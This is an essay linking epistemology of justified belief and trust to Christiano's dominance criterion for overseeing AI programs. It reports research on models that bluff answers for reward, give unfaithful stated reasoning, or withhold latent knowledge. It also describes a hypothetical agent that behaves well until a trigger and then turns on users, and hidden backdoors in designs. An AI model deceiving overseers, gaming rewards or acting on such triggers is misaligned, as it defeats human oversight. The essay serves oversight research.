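A justified belief can be true by luck. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that almost all epistemologists accept that such cases refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

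The dividing program can also be right by luck. Suppose someone enters 113,327, but a fault makes the program read the last digit as 9. The program carries out its divisions correctly, finds that 113,329 is prime and reports that the number entered is prime. The report is true only because 113,327 happens to be prime too. If the fault had changed the last digit to 1, the program would have rejected the number, because 113,321 = 13 × 23 × 379.

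A simple remedy is to require that no step in the reasoning be false. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false claim that Jones would get the job, and the report based on the misread number. But some false steps are harmless. If the dividing program wrongly calculated the square root of 113,327 as 350, it would also divide by 337, 347 and 349, but its answer would be just as well earned. The condition may also be too weak, because the constant program has no false step if it has no steps at all. To rule it out, we would have to attribute to it the false belief that every number is prime.

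Two other conditions concern what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. A belief is *sensitive* if the believer would not have held it had it been false, a condition associated with Robert Nozick. A belief is *safe* if the believer could not easily have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* contrasts this local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the case at hand, with a method's reliability across all or many of its uses.

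Sensitivity works well for questions such as whether a computer design has a backdoor. A program that approves every design is right about a safe one, but its belief is not sensitive, because it would have approved the design even with a backdoor.

Mathematical truths bring back the problem of logical counterfactuals, because 113,327 could not have been composite. On the usual theory of counterfactuals, any statement about what would happen in an impossible situation is automatically true. The constant program would therefore count as sensitive, because it would be true that the program would have rejected the number had it been composite. The program would also count as safe, because it could not have been wrong about this number.

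We can partly rescue safety by looking at how the same method performs on similar questions. The constant program also calls 113,325 prime, although it ends in 5. The dividing program makes no such mistakes. But we now have to decide which methods are the same and which questions are similar, so the generality problem returns. A version of the dividing program that tries only the primes below 100 is right about 113,327 but wrong about 113,353, which is 263 × 431. Whether its answer about 113,327 was safe depends on whether 113,353 is similar enough to count.

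Whether the stored-answer program's answer is earned or lucky depends on how easily its programmer could have stored a wrong one. That could easily have happened if the programmer tossed a coin, but not if they checked every division.

### Good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks why people need a concept of knowledge. Everyone depends on others for information, so people need to identify who will tell them the truth about a particular question. He argues that the concept developed to mark out these good informants. A good informant is likely to be right and has some feature that lets others recognise this.

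The dividing program is a good informant about primes for anyone who can read its code. The constant program gives the same answer for 113,327, but nobody who read its code would consult it. The stored-answer program is a good informant only if people can tell that its answer came from a calculation. The good-informant account is the philosophical account closest to Christiano's criterion, because it starts from someone who does not have the answer and has to decide whom to believe.

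One objection is that someone who knows something is not always a good informant. A program could carry out all 67 divisions, work out whether the number was prime, and then print a random answer, making it useless to anyone who asked. Craig allows for such cases by arguing that the concept of knowledge gradually became less tied to the needs of a particular enquirer. Christiano has less need to allow for them, because people can rely only on what A reports.

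Craig also distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as tree rings. It is unclear which of these a program is, but dominance requires only that A's estimates be available, so it applies either way.

A more serious objection is that people can need good informants without being able to tell who they are. A community that believed in numerology would choose the wrong ones, just as a superstitious evaluator would. Craig explains what the concept of knowledge is for, but people still need some other way to judge whether a method is good.

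Dogramaci asks a similar question about words such as "rational" and "justified". If people mainly want true beliefs, it is puzzling that they criticise Norman, whose method works, and praise Cohen's deceived believer, whose method fails. Dogramaci answers that using such words puts pressure on people to follow the same basic rules of reasoning. When you and I follow the same rules, I can accept your conclusion without seeing your evidence, because I would have drawn it from that evidence too. By contrast, somebody has to check many of Norman's claims independently to find out that he is reliable.

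This is why we can trust the dividing program after a short look at its code. It does what we would do if we had more patience. To check a program that uses an unfamiliar method, we would need a long list of numbers whose status we already knew.

Dogramaci's account also distinguishes trusting a report from calling it rational. He accepts that people who know Norman's record can rely on Norman's reports while criticising how he forms his beliefs. People who know about the demon can call the deceived believer rational and still ignore what he says about his surroundings. Dominance concerns only whether to rely on the report, so an evaluator who knows all the facts may trust a program whose beliefs most people would call unjustified, and distrust one whose beliefs they would call justified.

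Even with shared rules, people sometimes need the evidence as well as the conclusion. Dogramaci gives an example from the 2008 American presidential campaign. Hillary Clinton led early polls, which suggested that a woman would win a party's nomination. Barack Obama led later polls, which suggested that a black candidate would win it. Someone who kept only the two conclusions might expect a black woman to be nominated, which none of the polls suggested.

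Shared rules can also be bad rules. Gottlob Frege reasoned about sets using a principle he accepted as a law of logic until Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction. Dogramaci assumes that people can rationally believe their own rules are reliable, because he thinks the alternative is radical scepticism. He also suspects that very different sets of rules could serve a community equally well, which would make the choice between them partly conventional. If so, a program may fail to count as rational merely because it doesn't reason as we do.

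### What would it take for a language model to know something?

Researchers often say that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". By this kind of test, the constant program knows that 113,327 is prime. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, 4 and 5 count as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

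| A model knows a claim if the claim is true and... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| the model believes it and has a justification, such as a sound explanation | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| the model contains it in a store of knowledge, which needs no further analysis | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
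| the model believes it only because of a process aimed at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| the model believes it, and the belief leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

A single model can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. According to its answers, platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but mammals do not lay eggs. The last two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. It passes the second because it gave a sound explanation when asked to reason step by step, and the last because the belief that mammals do not lay eggs is usually correct.

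The primality programs show a weakness in the test for justification. Suppose we give the constant program a routine that calculates and prints the 67 remainders whenever someone asks for an explanation. The explanation would be sound, but the program would have answered "prime" without it. Goldman makes the same point about people, who may have a good argument for a belief but hold it for an unrelated reason. A model's explanation is evidence of justification only if the reasoning in it helped produce the answer.

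The definition that refers to a process aimed at truth takes this into account, and it was also the one most philosophers accepted, but it is much harder to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest studying a model's internal workings to distinguish recalling a fact from guessing, though they say how to test for intellectual virtue is still an open question.

When asked whether language models know anything at present, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that language models could know things in principle.

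### Does a model's confidence follow its evidence?

Another way to look for justification is to change a model's evidence and see whether its confidence changes accordingly. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from early 2024 since surpassed by newer ones. They started from the standard principle that evidence for a hypothesis should raise one's confidence in it, evidence against it should lower that confidence, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

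The models answered questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. Sometimes they received no evidence, and sometimes they received a correct explanation or an altered one. The results for school arithmetic problems show the differences most clearly:

| Explanation given to the model | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
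| None | 74.0% | 7.8% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| Correct | 99.8% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Wrong reasoning, right final answer | 98.8% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 54.0% |
| Conflicting with the correct explanation | 93.1% | 2.3% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| From a different problem | 76.5% | 6.6% | 89.0% | 19.5% |

The third row covers lucky explanations, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo was almost as confident after reading these as after reading correct ones. GPT-4o was less confident than with no explanation, which suggests that it detected a flaw in the reasoning. Its accuracy still more than doubled, perhaps because it often copied the final answer.

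In the fourth row, GPT-3.5-turbo became more confident while getting almost everything wrong, but it may still have followed its evidence. The principle concerns confidence in a fixed hypothesis, whereas these averages measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If the model adopted the wrong answer that the explanation supported, its confidence did follow its evidence, and the evidence was false. It would then be in the same position as Cohen's deceived believer.

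The problems were clearer on science questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence was 94.3% when it was given a correct explanation, and 94.5% when sentences contradicting half of that explanation were added. An explanation from a different question lowered its confidence from 85.1% to 71.4%, although irrelevant evidence should have made no difference. Its accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the irrelevant text seems to have interfered with its answers.

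Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence, which always contained the correct answer. For example, they attributed the same scientific claim either to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post online, and either to a controlled experiment or to a casual observation. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, but their answers were not always more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that the models respond to signs of reliability, such as the name of a respected source, but not whether they can tell when those signs are misleading.

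## Can an evaluator have good reason to trust a program nobody understands?

An evaluator can trust the dividing program after reading its code, because the code shows why the method works. But most programs that need an overseer have code that nobody can understand. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers the worry that his criterion requires very little in such cases. If C uses a clever method that the evaluator does not understand, C's beliefs may be excellent, but the evaluator has no reason to expect them to be. A could then ignore the method and still dominate C. If the evaluator trusts the method, A could presumably use it too.

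Christiano replies that people can have good reason to trust a method they do not understand. In his example, C searches through simple programs for one that predicts the labels on a set of images well, then runs that program on a new image. The evaluator may have no idea how the program works, but it knows how C found it, and simple programs that fit many past cases tend to keep working.

The evaluator therefore has inductive grounds to trust the program's label, and also some of the other beliefs one can ascribe to the program. For example, if the program recognises dogs partly by a typical curve, an observer can ascribe to it the belief that the new image contains that curve. A more sophisticated program might draw conclusions about the whole scene. A has to recover everything the program implies about the image. Otherwise, the evaluator could learn something from the program that A had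 missed.

Christiano's definition covers more than deliberate searches of this kind, because selection by success can also happen inside a larger process. In a large group of people, for example, ideas that work may spread by imitation until the group has accurate beliefs that nobody worked out.

### Rules learned from past cases

Let *f* be the program that C's search finds. Christiano asks whether A could match different kinds of *f* given the same past cases. The easiest kind to match makes deductions from general rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." Suppose *f* uses this rule to predict whether Bob is bluffing at poker, and was right in 27 of 30 past hands.

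A can follow the same deductions and work out how probable this record would be if the rule were sound. If a sound rule gives the right answer 90% of the time and a worthless one 50%, the record is about 62,000 times as probable with a sound rule as with a worthless one. If A initially gave the rule a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound, Bayes' theorem raises that to about 98%. A can now apply the rule to new hands and reach all of *f*'s conclusions, including the intermediate ones.

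The starting credence matters because C chose the rule for its success. If C had picked it from a million equally plausible rules, A should have started at about one in a million, and the same record would have raised that to only about 6%. It helps that C searches for simple programs, because there are fewer of them.

### Linking a program's numbers to the world

*f* may instead contain a model of how physical things behave, which it uses to simulate a situation and get the answer from the simulation. A can run the same model on the past cases and see that it predicts them well. But if the model represents only atoms and the evaluator asks about Alice's mood, A also needs a *bridging hypothesis*, a claim about which quantities in the program correspond to which facts in the world.

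Suppose a program accurately predicts whether a harbour will flood. One of its internal numbers has no label, but rises and falls about every 12 hours and 25 minutes. If this number is the height of the tide, that would explain its rhythm, because tides in many places have that period, and why it helps to predict floods. An evaluator could then use the program to predict how high the water will be tomorrow, although nobody designed it for that.

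Christiano says a bridging hypothesis becomes more credible if it explains further facts about the world, or if it explains why the program's numbers obey constraints that people already know to hold. He hopes that finding such a hypothesis will not be much harder than finding the program, because a model that predicts high-level facts must already encode part of the link to them. The difficulty matters because A[C] is supposed to be only slightly more powerful than C.

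### A matrix without labels

In one of Christiano's examples, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square table of numbers, or matrix. Each row and its matching column stand for the same uncertain statement. The number in row *i* and column *j* corresponds to the probability that statements *i* and *j* are both true, so each number on the diagonal corresponds to the probability of a single statement. One of these diagonal numbers is the forecast. The program only applies rules to numbers and contains no reference to statements or probabilities.

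Some of the rules come from logic. If statement *i* is known to be true, the probability of *i* and *j* together must equal the probability of *j*. If *i* and *j* together imply *k*, the probability of *i* and *j* cannot exceed that of *i* and *k*. The matrix must also be *positive semidefinite*, a condition that holds because the square of a weighted sum can never have a negative expectation. Among the matrices that meet these conditions, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. (Christiano uses the logarithm of the determinant, which picks out the same matrix.)

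Three statements are enough to illustrate this. The first is that the market will rise, the second is that interest rates will be cut, and the third is already known to be true. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities of the first and second, and suppose that a cut would guarantee a rise.

| | Market rises | Known fact | Rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rises | *x* | *x* | *y* |
| Known fact | *x* | 1 | *y* |
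| Rate cut | *y* | *y* | *y* |

The determinant is *y*(*x* − *y*)(1 − *x*). Its three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3, which gives *x* = 2/3 and *y* = 1/3. The program forecasts a rise with probability 2/3, and an observer can also attribute to it a credence of 1/3 in a rate cut.

One can defend this small result by noting that three combinations remain possible and that the program in effect treats them as equally likely. With hundreds of statements, there may be no defence this simple. Christiano doubts that A could rely on an argument for why the method works. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, and a version people could follow might be much longer than the program. He also does not expect every good method to have a clean argument for it.

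So A has to learn from the program's success. It can easily learn that the program's market forecasts are good. It is harder to learn that the 1/3 is a credence in a rate cut and that this credence deserves trust, because the past cases tested only the forecasts.

Christiano's solution relies on a reasoner that gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting credence. Such a reasoner could accept two separate claims: that the numbers in the matrix obey the rules that the probabilities of certain statements would obey, and that the program's forecasts happen to be good. Or it could accept the single claim that matrices with larger determinants describe the real world better when read as being about those statements. The single claim explains both why the numbers obey the rules and why the forecasts succeed, and it gives the reasoner a reason to trust the rest of the matrix.

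To see how much simplicity could matter, suppose the two separate claims take 40 and 30 bits to write down, the single claim takes 50, and each extra bit halves the starting credence. The single claim then starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as the two separate claims together, and it keeps that advantage if both explanations fit the data equally well.

These lengths are invented, and the argument depends on the single claim being shorter. Christiano hopes it is shorter exactly when people would, on reflection, agree that the matrix describes reality, but he calls the discussion "pretty speculative". The argument could fail for the harbour program, whose unlabelled number might represent the height of the water or the reading on the harbour's tide gauge. Both hypotheses explain the rhythm and the successful forecasts. They differ only when the gauge is faulty, and a preference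 for simplicity could favour either.

### A program that designs another program

Sometimes an evaluator has no track record to learn from. People often trust new code after little testing because they have reasons to think it will work. A trained AI system might similarly work out a new strategy by reasoning and start using it with little testing. Christiano describes this as a program *f* that designs another program, *g*. The evaluator trusts *g* because it trusts *f* and *f* trusts *g*.

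If A already dominates *f*, and *f* has good reasons to think that *g* will work, then A should know those reasons and believe that *g* will work too. Matching *g* is then the same problem as before, except that the starting point now includes *f*'s knowledge as well as the evaluator's.

An evaluator can learn more from a program's reasons than from its track record. Suppose *f* designs a quick test for primes, which calls a number *n* prime if 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. The test is right about every number from 3 to 340, but it calls 341 prime, although 341 = 11 × 31. Nobody could have foreseen this mistake from the 338 correct answers alone. But suppose the evaluator knew that *f* chose the test because of a theorem of Fermat's. The evaluator could then have found the gap in *f*'s reasoning, because the theorem guarantees that every odd prime passes the test, but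 not that every number that passes is prime.

Good reasons can also make a track record almost unnecessary. Christiano's example is an automated mathematician that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a proof checker. People who trust the checker hardly need to see a long list of correct theorems before trusting the mathematician.

Christiano is tentatively optimistic about programs that design other programs, but he worries more about opaque methods that simply seem to work. If *f* chose *g* by such a method, A can't recover any reasons for trusting *g* from that choice, so A's trust in *g* depends on *f*'s record of choosing well.

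### Does every good method have a simple explanation?

A's task would be easier if every good method had a reasonably simple explanation, but some may not. A method that keeps succeeding on new cases must be using some regularity in the world. That is some reason to expect a simple explanation, though a regularity can take a long time to state. Computers, for example, play certain chess endings perfectly by looking up moves in tables calculated backwards from checkmate. Strong players often cannot say why one of these moves wins, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the calculation.

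We can still trust the tables because the calculation covered every possible reply. Someone can have a simple explanation of why a method is reliable without having one for each of its answers. That is enough for trust, and A can reproduce the answers by running the method.

Christiano's argument about the matrix requires only a bridging hypothesis that A can find, which is less than a simple explanation of why the method works. But A may not be able to find one. If the link between a program's numbers and the world is extremely complicated, an interpreter who supplies it may be doing the "hard work", so the resulting beliefs do not count as C's. The harder cases for the argument are those where the link is simple enough for the beliefs to count as C's, but A cannot find it with the resources it has. Christiano hopes that the search will be manageable, but he has no proof.

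### When is a good record evidence?

Lipton (2000) argues in *Tracking Track Records* that a record of past success supports a conclusion when one would not have drawn that conclusion had it been false. This is the sensitivity condition applied to inferences. For example, an informant's honesty in the cases people checked is a reason to trust him in another case if he would have lied in the checked cases too, had he been inclined to lie in the new one.

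Someone must also have checked the record independently. If the only evidence that an instrument was accurate in the past is that people trusted its readings, its record gives no further reason to trust it. Even a perfect record is not enough, because any successful theory has rivals that make the same successful predictions but disagree about something else. The evaluator therefore also needs some idea of what connects the checked cases to the new one.

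Relying on records can even make a group less accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values from 0 to 1. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once and updated their beliefs with some random error. They worked alone in one version, while in another most also gave some weight to the average belief of the colleagues with the best records of predicting the tosses. Everyone could see all the records, which were complete and correct.

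On average over 600 runs, the scientists who consulted colleagues had less accurate beliefs than those who worked alone, and being widely consulted was a much weaker sign of accuracy. Huang explains that some scientists had good records early on because they were lucky, and their errors spread when others consulted them. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that the scientists could hardly be told apart by their records. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.7 and two scientists estimate it at 0.7 and 0.72. The expected gap between their total squared errors reaches twice its standard deviation only after more than 8,000 tosses.

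The scientists were much more accurate when they waited until 50 tosses were on record before consulting anyone. It also helped, though less, to have half of them choose colleagues at random. An evaluator who only tracks how accurate A and C are does not cause this problem, because the programs still form their beliefs separately. The problem could return if developers trained each program on the answers of whichever program had the best record so far.

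### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

An overseer most needs A's help with questions whose answers people cannot check, and A's record includes no such questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on some of a program's answers cannot guarantee that the program will answer other questions honestly. They call an answer honest if it is the one to which the program assigns the highest probability of being true.

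In one of their examples, an engineer trains a program to classify code as correct or incorrect, and all of the engineer's labels are right. As with the two reporters in the vault example, nobody can tell from the answers in training whether the program has learned to predict which code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

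The theorem applies to training methods that do not favor any one of the programs that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce a program that reports what the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes even in training, every optimal program will do this.

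The first result shows only that the failure is possible. A training method could avoid it by preferring some programs to others that behave identically in training, for example because they are simpler. But the simpler program could be the one that predicts the engineer. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well accuracy and honesty carry over in practice.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how training on questions of one difficulty affects accuracy on questions of another. They used the past answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest on questions of similar difficulty and shrank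 as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but their accuracy fell quickly on the harder half.

Some earlier studies found that models trained on easy questions do almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues suggest that their results differ partly because those studies relied on human judgements of difficulty, which often do not match what is hard for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one mathematics benchmark, but −0.08 in another. This mismatch also limits what an overseer can learn from the experiment, because the overseer is concerned with questions too hard for people to check.

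A program can give a dishonest report even when it has the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to say whether a program was correct. A model could call the program correct, which no test could fully confirm, or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed, which a test could confirm. The reward was *b* for answering "correct", whether or not this was true, and *r* for giving an input that exposed a bug.

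If a model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability *p* and each success earns *r*, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns *pr* on average, whereas bluffing that the program is "correct" always earns *b*. The model should therefore stay honest when *pr*/*b* is above 1. One code model had a *p* of 0.735, so with *r* = 1 the reward for "correct" had to be below 0.735. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school arithmetic, and every run above it ended with honesty above 20%. In one set of puzzles with a ratio of 0.92, three runs ended with the model giving the honest verdict on only 20–47% of the items where it could bluff.

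Rewarding models much more for finding bugs caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. In one of the puzzle settings, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the model's internal values after the model had stopped giving honest verdicts. The model had kept the information, but people could no longer get it by asking. The researchers rewarded unchecked answers on purpose, so the experiment shows how bluffing can arise, not how common it is in deployed systems.

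Other results are more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compares 14 models on the same 3,000 items. Models that scored better for honesty on unanswerable questions also tended to score better for honesty on obscure facts, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between the types of question. Honesty on one type is therefore a useful guide for choosing between models. But a high correlation does not mean a model is equally honest on both types, and the study relied on being able to score every item. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit their mistakes also became more honest about hidden objectives. Those objectives came from the models' instructions, so the result may not hold for objectives that arise during training.

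An evaluator who uses one program to check another's answers still needs a reason to trust the checker. *UQ* (2025) tests models on questions that had no known answer. An automated validator passed answers to 144 of them. People managed to check 91 of these and accepted only 10, about 11%. Newer models may do better, but someone would again have to check a sample by other means to find out.

A program with a good general record can also fail on one subject. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B model answered 99% of general factual questions correctly and 77.8% of questions about chakras. After a conversation about chakras, it still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, but none of the chakra questions. By Lipton's test, its accuracy on general facts was poor evidence of its accuracy on chakras, because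 it stayed high even when the chakra answers were wrong.

### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text showed how they reached their answers, an evaluator could judge their reasons as well as their track records. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines stated reasoning as faithful when the question affects the answer only through that reasoning, and not also through a shortcut that the text leaves out.

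Researchers can test for a shortcut by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the text has left out something that mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models often do this, and that some keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. However, the reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although that comparison used only one kind of hint and one benchmark.

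Better models do not necessarily give more useful explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares seven models on five benchmarks, using three other language models to judge how well the explanations helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The more accurate models did not score higher. On school arithmetic, some of the strongest models scored much worse than smaller ones when their answers were wrong, which is when an evaluator most needs help.

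If the program *f* that designs *g* is a language model, its written case for *g* may not contain the reasons it chose *g*. An evaluator can test this by altering a step in the reasoning and seeing whether *f* still chooses the same design. If it does, the choice probably didn't depend on that step.

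## Is the evaluator's trust enough, and whose trust counts?

An evaluator may trust A after reading its code, studying its record or testing its stated reasons. Any of these can mislead, so the evaluator can judge that A dominates C even though A is wrong where C is right. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano grants that people would naturally want A to actually be better informed. Since no program could meet that standard on every question, he argues that trust is good enough for the purpose.

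### Removing a reason to worry

Christiano begins with the argument that makes people want an overseer, which is that C may find a way to cause harm that A cannot detect, so they should expect harm. Suppose C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If A dominates C, the evaluator expects A to know about any backdoor that would let an attacker in, so the argument no longer works. Harm may still have other causes, and Christiano thinks people should keep looking for them.

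A commenter asked whether "not expecting" C to succeed meant only that its success was less likely than not. Christiano replied that the condition is much stronger than a fixed probability of failure. Suppose A gives each of 1,000 designs a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and ten of them do. An engineer who picks a design at random has a 1% chance of getting a backdoor. But if C knows which ten are bad and chooses the design, the risk can be 100%, even though A's estimates were right on average. An evaluator who thought C might have this advantage would not accept A's 1% estimate for the design C chose, so A would not dominate C.

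C might also exploit a flaw in A's reasoning, such as a habit of confusing two importantly different quantities. Christiano answers that A would know about the flaw and, if it still reasons this way, in some sense endorses doing so. This is less reassuring than the backdoor case, because knowing about a flaw does not always cure it. People who know they underestimate how long their work will take often keep doing so. But if the evaluator could foresee the resulting errors, it would correct A's estimates instead of adopting them, and A would fail the test.

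The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI safety by Rohin Shah, includes a short version of the argument for an agent in training. Let U(*a*) be the real value of an action *a*. A rewards the agent with its own estimate of that value, 𝔼₁[U(*a*)], and the argument assumes that the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. If the agent chooses *a* over *b*, A must think *a* at least as good. An evaluator who trusts A and learns of the choice then has

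𝔼[U(*a*) − U(*b*) | the agent chooses *a*] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[U(*a*) − U(*b*)] | the agent chooses *a*] ≥ 0.

So the evaluator expects the agent's choice to be the right one. The argument never shows that *a* really is better, because the outer expectation on both sides is the evaluator's.

It also doesn't cover an agent that stops following the reward after training. Shah describes an agent that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes, and then turns on its users. It's hard to say that the agent "knows" during training that it will do this. A could therefore know everything the agent knows and still miss the danger.

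### Dangers that nobody has noticed

Christiano's argument can seem to excuse any danger that people are not perceptive enough to see. An evaluator who has never heard of backdoors does not expect one, but that would be an odd reason to call a design safe.

However, dominance also requires the evaluator's trust to survive any finite amount of information about what both programs believe. A passes only if none of this information is something the evaluator would regard as a reason to expect harm from C. For example, even if the evaluator has never heard of backdoors, A fails if the evaluator would be alarmed to learn that C believes a hidden circuit will let an attacker take control, while A has no such belief.

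This answers the worry about ignorance well, as long as the missing facts concern A and C. In the comments on the Alignment Newsletter, Shah explained that the information may come from those two programs but not from other agents. A third program might know about a danger that A and C both missed, and the evaluator would then have no reason to prefer A's opinion.

The answer works less well against bad judgement. An evaluator who has decided to believe A whatever happens will pass the test more easily than anyone, because no information about C can change its mind. Trust that survives new information is a good sign only if the evaluator would have lost that trust had A been unreliable.

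However, people can allow for dangers they cannot name. An engineer who finds nothing wrong with a design may still think that one approved design in fifty has a flaw of a kind nobody has thought of. That engineer will not adopt A's estimate of 1%, so A does not dominate C from the engineer's standpoint. The objection is therefore strongest when the evaluator is both unaware of a danger and confident that there is none.

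Some ways of building A could produce this confidence. Shah points out that the most convincing argument in a debate may convince the judge for the wrong reasons. Dominance does not exclude such arguments, because it requires only that the evaluator trust the result. Shah believed, though he wasn't sure, that Christiano hoped to deal with them partly by limiting what the human judge sees.

### Coherent trust can be badly misplaced

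Suppose A and C disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and A always gives its own answer a credence of 0.9. The evaluator expects A to be right on 900 of them, and nothing it could learn about either program's beliefs would change that expectation. In fact, A is right on 400 and C is right on the other 600.

The evaluator's beliefs are coherent. Its credences add up properly, and it adopts A's 0.9 each time, as dominance requires. It expects A's average squared error to be 0.09, but the actual average is 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 that A would have scored by answering 1/2 every time.

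Coherence protects the evaluator from sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but not from bets that turn out badly. If it buys an 85-cent ticket that pays $1 when A is right, it will expect to make 5 cents but will lose 45 cents on average.

For trust to deliver the truth on average, the evaluator must be right about A's errors. Dominance can be written as 𝔼[X − 𝔼₁[X] | F] = 0, which says that the evaluator expects A's errors to cancel out, whatever it learns about the programs' beliefs. Let M be the real average over all the cases in which people rely on A. They also need

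M[X − 𝔼₁[X] | F] = 0.

If X is 1 when A's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, this average is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 in the example. If the average were 0 for every combination of reports from A and C, A's average squared error could not be higher than C's.

The evaluator can be wrong about much else. Suppose it believes that half of all designs have backdoors when only a tenth do. If A inspects every circuit and never makes a mistake, the evaluator's error does no harm. But suppose A shares the error and relies on a test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a backdoor. When the test reports a backdoor, A reports a credence of 0.9 and the evaluator agrees, although only half of the designs it flags have one. Comparing A's beliefs with the evaluator's would not reveal the error, because they share it.

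Checking some of the answers might correct an evaluator's misplaced trust. Suppose the evaluator is 99% sure that A is right in 90% of its disagreements with C, and leaves a 1% chance that A is right in only 40%. If people then settle ten disagreements and find that A was right in four, the evaluator's credence in the lower figure should rise to about 95%. An evaluator who had given the lower figure no credence would still be certain of the 90% figure after the same ten cases. But people often want an overseer because they can't settle the disagreements themselves.

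These examples do not give the evaluator a better rule to follow. Someone deciding whether to build a design can act only on what they believe, so requiring that A really be better informed would in practice mean requiring them to believe that it is. Christiano's argument therefore works as advice to the evaluator, but an onlooker who knew that A was right only 40% of the time would have good reason to worry.

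### Facts that only the evaluator knows

The evaluator and the onlooker would reach different verdicts on the same two programs. This dependence on who is judging also has the awkward consequence that A must know every fact the evaluator knows. Otherwise, the evaluator will prefer its own answer to A's on some question.

A reader of the Alignment Newsletter asked whether this applied only when the evaluator was one of the computations A had to match. Shah replied that it always applies. So an answerer built to oversee an adding program would have to know what the evaluator ate for breakfast. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's hope that A needs to be only slightly more powerful than C.

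A commenter's proposed repair, which lets the evaluator adjust A's estimate, does not remove the demand, as the two envelopes example showed. A can fail to meet it even when C is a copy of A with exactly the same beliefs. Suppose A estimates one quantity at 10 and another at 20, and says 15 because it does not know which of them is X. An evaluator who knows only that X is the second quantity may accept the 15 at first, but will move to 20 on learning that A estimates that quantity at 20.

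In a case this simple, the evaluator can tell A that X is the second quantity, and A will answer 20. This suggests comparing the evaluator's estimate with the one A would give after learning what the evaluator knows. That would work for facts that someone can state, but A cannot use evidence that nobody can put into words or show to it. For example, an experienced engineer may sense that a circuit looks wrong without being able to say why.

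### Evaluators who disagree

Christiano illustrates the problem with debates with different judges. From Paul's standpoint, a debate judged by Paul may dominate C, but a debate judged by Alice cannot unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

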